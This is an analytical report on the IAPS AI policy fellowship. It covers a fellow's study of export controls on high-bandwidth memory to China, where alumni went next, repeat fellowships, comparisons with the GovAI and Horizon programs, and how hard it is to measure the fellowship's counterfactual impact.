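Raghav Akula, a student at Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, worked on compute governance and US-China strategy during his fellowship, according to AI Frontiers' *Raghav Akula*. He wrote AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), published on 2 February, with the IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald. The article covers a part of the AI chip that gets less public attention than the processor.

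AI processors often sit idle while they wait for data. High-bandwidth memory shortens the wait. Manufacturers stack layers of memory, connect them with tiny vertical links and place the stack right beside the processor, so data can travel through many channels at once. This memory now accounts for half the cost of producing an AI chip.

High-bandwidth memory is also a promising target for export controls. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make 97% of it. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading producer of conventional memory, is developing a generation of high-bandwidth memory that is three to four years behind theirs. In December 2024, the United States restricted sales of the memory and equipment for making it to China. Akula and Grunewald found four main gaps in these restrictions.

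| Gap | What it allows | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for Japanese and Dutch equipment makers; no controls on tools for hybrid bonding, a newer way of joining the layers | China can buy older chipmaking machines and prepare for later generations of memory | Press the Netherlands to stop servicing machines in China, and perhaps to end remaining sales; control hybrid bonding tools |
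| Nine months of official signals, then a month between announcement and enforcement | Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung memory | Give almost no notice of new rules |
| CXMT is not on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist | CXMT can still buy foreign equipment | Add CXMT, and press Japan to bring its export laws into line |
| No restriction on memory already attached to a processor | Taiwanese companies reportedly shipped memory on simple chips from which buyers could remove it | Warn suppliers, investigate offenders, reward whistleblowers and increase the enforcement budget |

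The stockpile is the largest loss, and new rules cannot undo it. Akula and Grunewald estimate that it holds 13 million memory stacks, 7 million of which Chinese companies acquired in the final month. They estimate that the full stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each, if none are defective. For chips that use memory made in China, they assume that only 70% will work. At that rate, the stockpile would supply about 1.1 million working chips.

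They expect Chinese manufacturers to make about 7 million units in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips, but call the estimate highly uncertain. (The article calls these units "dies", which are single layers, but the arithmetic works only if they are complete stacks.) On these figures, the stockpile equals nearly two years of Chinese production. CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027, so tighter controls on machinery would take time to have much effect.

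The proposals also conflict with each other. Akula and Grunewald want Washington to act quickly, without waiting for full agreement from its allies, but their plan depends on the Netherlands to stop servicing machines and on Japan to restrict Tokyo Electron, a major company that earns 45% of its revenue in China. Surprising these governments with one set of rules could make them less willing to help with the next. Akula and Grunewald acknowledge this trade-off and choose speed. As a last resort, the United States could withdraw Japan's exemption.

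American policy was moving the other way when the article appeared. In November 2025, during trade talks with China, the US Commerce Department suspended a rule for one year that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries controlled by blacklisted companies. It had reportedly considered blacklisting CXMT that May, but seemed to have dropped the idea. The Trump administration had also decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with considerably more memory bandwidth than Chinese alternatives.

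One purpose of the H200 decision was to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei. Akula and Grunewald argue that this makes memory controls more important, since Huawei will compete better if it can get good memory. That is reasonable, but every H200 sold to a Chinese company also gives it the memory performance that the controls were meant to deny.

The whistleblower proposal reached Congress in April 2025, when senators from both parties introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. IAPS says the bill incorporated its research, so the article's support for the bill is partly IAPS backing its own idea.

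### Other projects, and the 2026 cohort so far

Bruna Avellar, another 2025 fellow, worked with RAND on verifying chip export controls, a problem Burga had approached through hardware a year earlier. Rafael Andersson Lipcsey, also a 2025 fellow, worked on a distributed AI strategy for Europe.

Much less is public about the 2026 projects. IAPS's roster gives only biographies, but its announcement for 2027 describes the work of two fellows. One of them, the engineer Severin Field, published a blog post on what AI researchers think about self-improving AI. According to IAPS, he also contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI, which the announcement listed as forthcoming.

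The other is Bourcicot, who worked with The Future Society to help implement state AI safety laws. She also brought senior people together to develop tools and policy for verification. IAPS does not say which states' laws she worked on, who came to the meetings or what they agreed.

It is too early to conclude that the 2026 cohort was less productive. The standard 2026 program ended on 21 August, and a fellow with a 12-week extension would have finished in mid-November. Burga's paper came out two months after his fellowship ended, and Akula's article came out about ten weeks after the 2025 program ended. With similar delays, research by the fellows who stayed longest would appear in early 2027.

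Some of the fellows' work will probably never become public. IAPS says fellows draft briefings, organize meetings, review draft legislation and help with technical guidelines. A briefing goes to the official who needs it, and people at a private meeting speak more freely if nobody publishes their remarks. When a fellow improves a bill or a guideline, it comes out under the name of a legislator or an agency. Fellows who still work for a government or serve in the military may also need permission to publish.

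A cohort with more senior officials could therefore have more influence on policy than its predecessors and still publish less. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in 2026. IAPS published at least a short description of every 2024 fellow's project. Similar descriptions for 2026 would show what the other 26 people worked on.

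## Where do fellows go afterwards, and how much is due to the fellowship?

IAPS has published every fellow's next step only for the first cohort, in 2024. A few months after that program ended, seven of the twelve fellows had started or accepted a new post, according to IAPS.

| Fellow | Next step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Romeo Dean | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit started by a former OpenAI researcher, after finishing his master's degree | New post |
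| Rida Fayyaz | Senior technical program manager in responsible AI, Microsoft | New post |
| Vinay Hiremath | International policy and standards, GovAI | New post |
| Amin Oueslati | Associate, The Future Society, Berlin | New post |
| Jonathan Schmidt | Analyst, The Future Society, Brussels | New post |
| Tereza Zoumpalova | Associate, The Future Society, Paris | New post |
| Tao Burga | Nonresident fellow, Institute for Progress; research at New York University | New post |
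| Christian Chung | Fellowship at RAND, alongside his doctorate | Further fellowship or study |
| Christopher Covino | Same job at the US cybersecurity agency; part-time advisor to IAPS | Earlier work continued |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | Research affiliate at Oxford; joint project with IAPS | Earlier work continued |
| Ulysse Richard | UN Office for Disarmament Affairs; master's thesis | Earlier work continued |
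| Jamie Bernardi | Hoped to find a role in UK AI policy | Plan only |

Oueslati, Schmidt and Zoumpalova took three of the seven new posts, all at The Future Society, where they had done their fellowship projects. Their jobs largely continued those projects. Oueslati, for example, kept representing the organization in the same two working groups on the EU Code of Practice. The fellowship in effect gave the fellows and the organization a three-month trial of each other. These hires are the best evidence that the program changed anyone's career, although The Future Society might have hired the same people without it.

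The link is weaker for some of the others. Fayyaz had managed technical projects at Tesla and Apple before managing them at Microsoft, so the fellowship may have helped more with the move into responsible AI than with getting a job at a large technology company.

### Later careers

Dean took the job he had planned to take. He forecasts AI scenarios at the AI Futures Project, focusing on computing power and security, according to *Romeo Dean*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. CNAS's *Tao Burga* confirms that Burga's first steps also matched IAPS's description. He has since become a Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress, where he works on export controls and AI security, according to IFP's *Tao Burga*.

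Adan moved further from her original plan. IAPS reports that she co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford.

Dave Banerjee, a 2025 fellow, became a researcher at IAPS. He has recently worked there on extreme concentration of power, including how to automate oversight of AI systems that governments use. He had previously been a security engineer and a research manager at ERA, which runs another AI fellowship, according to MATS's *Dave Banerjee*. He therefore already knew the field well when IAPS selected him.

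IAPS says alumni have gone on to full-time roles in industry, government and think tanks. The seven employers it names are IAPS itself, The Future Society, RAND, the AI Futures Project, the Institute for Progress, the Center for Health Security and the Future of Life Institute. None of them is a company or a government agency. Careers already described in this report account for at least four of the seven, and Chung's fellowship may account for RAND.

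The list doesn't include a placement rate, the number of alumni at each organization, how long they stayed, or how many looked for a policy job without finding one. IAPS has selected 69 fellows over three rounds, so a list of seven employers could come from a very successful program or a fairly ordinary one.

### Fellows who do more than one fellowship

To find out where fellows go across the field, one researcher analyzed by hand 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine programs, including IAPS, GovAI, MATS, ERA and Pivotal. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, 80 (12.4%) beforehand and 72 (11.1%) afterwards. Some did both.

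The sample included only 12 people from IAPS. Four had done an earlier fellowship and none had done a later one. The sample is too small to compare IAPS with other programs, and the figures may be incomplete. The same dataset has nine direct links between IAPS and GovAI, which is hard to reconcile with only four IAPS alumni having done another fellowship. Chung's plan to go to RAND also seems inconsistent with no one having done a later fellowship, unless he was missing from the sample or RAND's program was not counted.

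The researcher acknowledged that the choice of nine programs was somewhat arbitrary, and that the profiles covered perhaps a third to a half of all alumni because many people do not list their fellowship on LinkedIn. People are also less likely to list less prestigious programs, so the true share with several fellowships may be higher.

A rougher estimate from the same project put the share of alumni still working in AI safety at about 80%. The researcher produced it quickly with AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. One reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, about twice as many as the dataset contained. The reader suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to mention the program, which would make 80% too high. Another reader asked how many alumni had gone to the leading AI developers, since people worried about AI risk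 disagree about whether such jobs help. The researcher estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those on safety teams.

IAPS's biographies show the same movement between programs. Bernardi was a GovAI fellow before he came to IAPS in 2024. Adan was also a summer fellow at GovAI, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, though the order of her two fellowships is unclear. According to IAPS's *Tao Burga*, Burga had done research at Pivotal on how institutions make decisions.

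At least five of the 28 fellows on the 2026 IAPS roster had experience of similar programs. Calvin Duff came from GovAI and Severin Field from MATS. Kristina Kempkey had done research at MATS and FIG. Maximus Rafla had been a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Jonathan Iwry at the Institute for Law and AI.

The researcher thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship afterwards. Places are scarce, so an experienced fellow takes one that could have gone to a newcomer. Some people may also return mainly for the money, in which case a grant would be simpler.

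Several readers were less worried. One compared fellowships to the internships that undergraduates do with different employers. Another saw a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change, which may take one person three months and another six.

The second view fits most of the IAPS cases better. Field moved from technical safety research to policy, so his second program taught him something different. Duff's case looks more like repetition, since GovAI also works on AI policy, but he had spent a decade as a British diplomat and was still new to the field. More than half of one recent IAPS cohort extended their stay, which also suggests that three months is too short for many people. Longer fellowships might make some second fellowships unnecessary.

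### The closest alternatives

GovAI, a think tank founded at Yale in 2016 and now based in London, runs the most similar programs. The Horizon Fellowship also aims to bring people into policy careers, but it pays them to do a full-time policy job. The table gives the terms for 2027.

| Program | Length | Pay | Host | Destinations the organizer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 12 weeks, with possible extension | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in D.C. or London | IAPS or a partner organization | Think tanks, industry, government; no rate |
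| GovAI, D.C. | 12 weeks | $21,000 | GovAI | Government, think tanks, AI companies, universities; no separate rate |
| GovAI, London | 12 weeks | £12,000 | GovAI | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role after a year |
| Horizon | 6 or 12 months, with possible renewal | Base salary of $78,000 to over $190,000, plus benefits | Federal agency, Congress or think tank | Over 90% in full-time policy or government roles |

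IAPS is the only one of these programs that lets fellows work from home after the opening residency. GovAI requires fellows to attend in person. It sponsors temporary visas for London, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, but its D.C. program accepts only people with the right to work in the United States. GovAI's researchers have more freedom than most IAPS fellows, since they choose their own topic after two weeks of exploring the field. GovAI's fellowships run from 18 January to 9 April 2027 and the IAPS round starts in February, so nobody could do both full-time.

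Horizon trains its fellows part-time and remotely from January to March, then helps them find a host. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. More experienced ones can also work in Congress or the executive branch, and the host directs their work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's announcement, lists past placements including the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Senate Commerce Committee. Horizon fellows may work in such an office for up to two years, whereas IAPS fellows can write a memo for one.

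For beginners, the difference in pay is smaller than it looks in the table. If Horizon's salaries are annual rates, a junior fellow there earns $78,000 a year, the same as the basic IAPS stipend of $1,500 a week over 52 weeks. The gap is much wider for experienced people. The IAPS Senior Fellow stipend is equivalent to $104,000 a year before any location supplement, compared with at least $190,000 at Horizon.

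The placement rates are not comparable enough to rank the fellowships. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts people who were in longer-term AI governance roles a year after the fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. Horizon uses a broader category, full-time roles in policy and government. Its fellows have also already done such a job for at least six months. GovAI's figure cannot include its D.C. fellows, because the first of them started in October 2025.

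Seven of twelve IAPS fellows (58%) took new posts, a share very close to GovAI's. But IAPS counted first steps within a few months, and one person more or fewer would change the share by eight percentage points.

### Training researchers for jobs outside research

Critics say AI safety's training programs mostly select and train researchers, while employers have trouble filling other jobs. By one critic's count, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people outside research, and each of the three accepted at most 2% of its applicants. The same critic cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that funds much of this field. The leaders most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and media engagement.

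The critic worried mainly about selection. If people usually enter AI policy through a research fellowship, those who later run organizations or talk to politicians will have first proved themselves as researchers. Someone who is good at research but outstanding at advocacy may never reach those roles. Applicants may also conclude that research is the only useful career, and keep applying for research fellowships when they could be contacting employers.

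Experienced managers replied that they can teach a technical person to lead a team by gradually giving them more responsibility, but cannot easily teach a manager mathematics. This is a good defense of technical programs, but it applies less to AI policy, where a congressional office may need someone who understands legislation more than someone who can train a model. IAPS itself does not require a technical background.

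Another reason organizations offer fewer beginners' places outside research is that a badly run event or a payroll mistake can harm the organization, whereas a weak research paper usually wastes only a mentor's time.

GovAI agrees that the shortage exists. Its annual report described growing demand for operations and communications staff, research and program managers, and people who deal with policymakers. GovAI began an Applied Track in London in the summer of 2026. Fellows there have organized events, planned an organization's publicity and designed training for policymakers, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. GovAI and partners such as the UK AI Security Institute propose the projects.

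IAPS's Applied Track, which starts in 2027, takes a similar but narrower approach. Judging by IAPS's examples of past projects, the track will probably help future policy staff more than future fundraisers or office managers. IAPS has not announced how many of its 45 places will go to this track. Zoumpalova's experience is encouraging, though, since she spent her fellowship running a public consultation and then got a job with the organization that supervised her.

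### Would they have found these jobs anyway?

A fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to its fellows and what would have happened to them without it. Placement figures show only where the fellows went.

The most serious problem is selection. IAPS chose about one in 190 applicants for 2025, and it looks for qualities that employers in AI policy are likely to want too. People who can get through several rounds of tests and interviews would often find good jobs without a fellowship, so a program that taught them nothing could still have an impressive list of alumni.

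Many fellows also already worked in the field. At least seven members of the 2026 cohort had worked on AI policy or strategy before they arrived, including Nicoleta Kyosovska at a Brussels think tank. If they return to their old jobs, a count of alumni in AI policy will include them as successes. A better measure for them would be whether they took on different work or did their existing work better.

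People who do several fellowships can be counted more than once. Bernardi and Adan are alumni of both GovAI and IAPS, so each organization can truthfully include their later jobs in its results, but neither can show how much its fellowship contributed to them.

Finally, nearly all the information comes from organizations that want applicants and donors. IAPS's announcement for 2027 features four former fellows, who were probably chosen because they have done well. The outside profiles of Dean, Burga and Banerjee confirm where they work, but not why they were hired.

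A useful study would compare fellows with applicants who almost got in. For two years, IAPS could follow everyone who reached the final interview, whether accepted or rejected, and record their jobs in the same way. The two groups would still differ a little, because IAPS presumably picked the stronger candidates. To remove that difference, it could choose by lottery among finalists it considers equally good.

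Small cohorts would limit what such a study could find. If IAPS followed 45 fellows and 45 similar finalists, and about half of each group would end up in AI policy anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of that size would reduce this margin to about 12 points, so the study would detect a large effect but could miss a modest one.

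The result would also depend on what the rejected finalists did next. Some would go to GovAI or Horizon, so the study would partly compare IAPS with those programs. That is the right comparison for an applicant with several offers. A donor deciding whether the field needs another fellowship would also want to know what happened to the rejected finalists who didn't get into another one.

The fellowship could change fellows' careers a lot but benefit AI policy much less, because somebody else might have filled the same jobs. The Future Society needed people to work on the EU Code of Practice with or without IAPS. If it would otherwise have hired someone almost as good as Oueslati, the fellowship made much more difference to his career than to the Code. If it would have left the post empty, the Code benefited much more. Finding out would require asking employers about their other candidates,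 as well as asking fellows about their careers.
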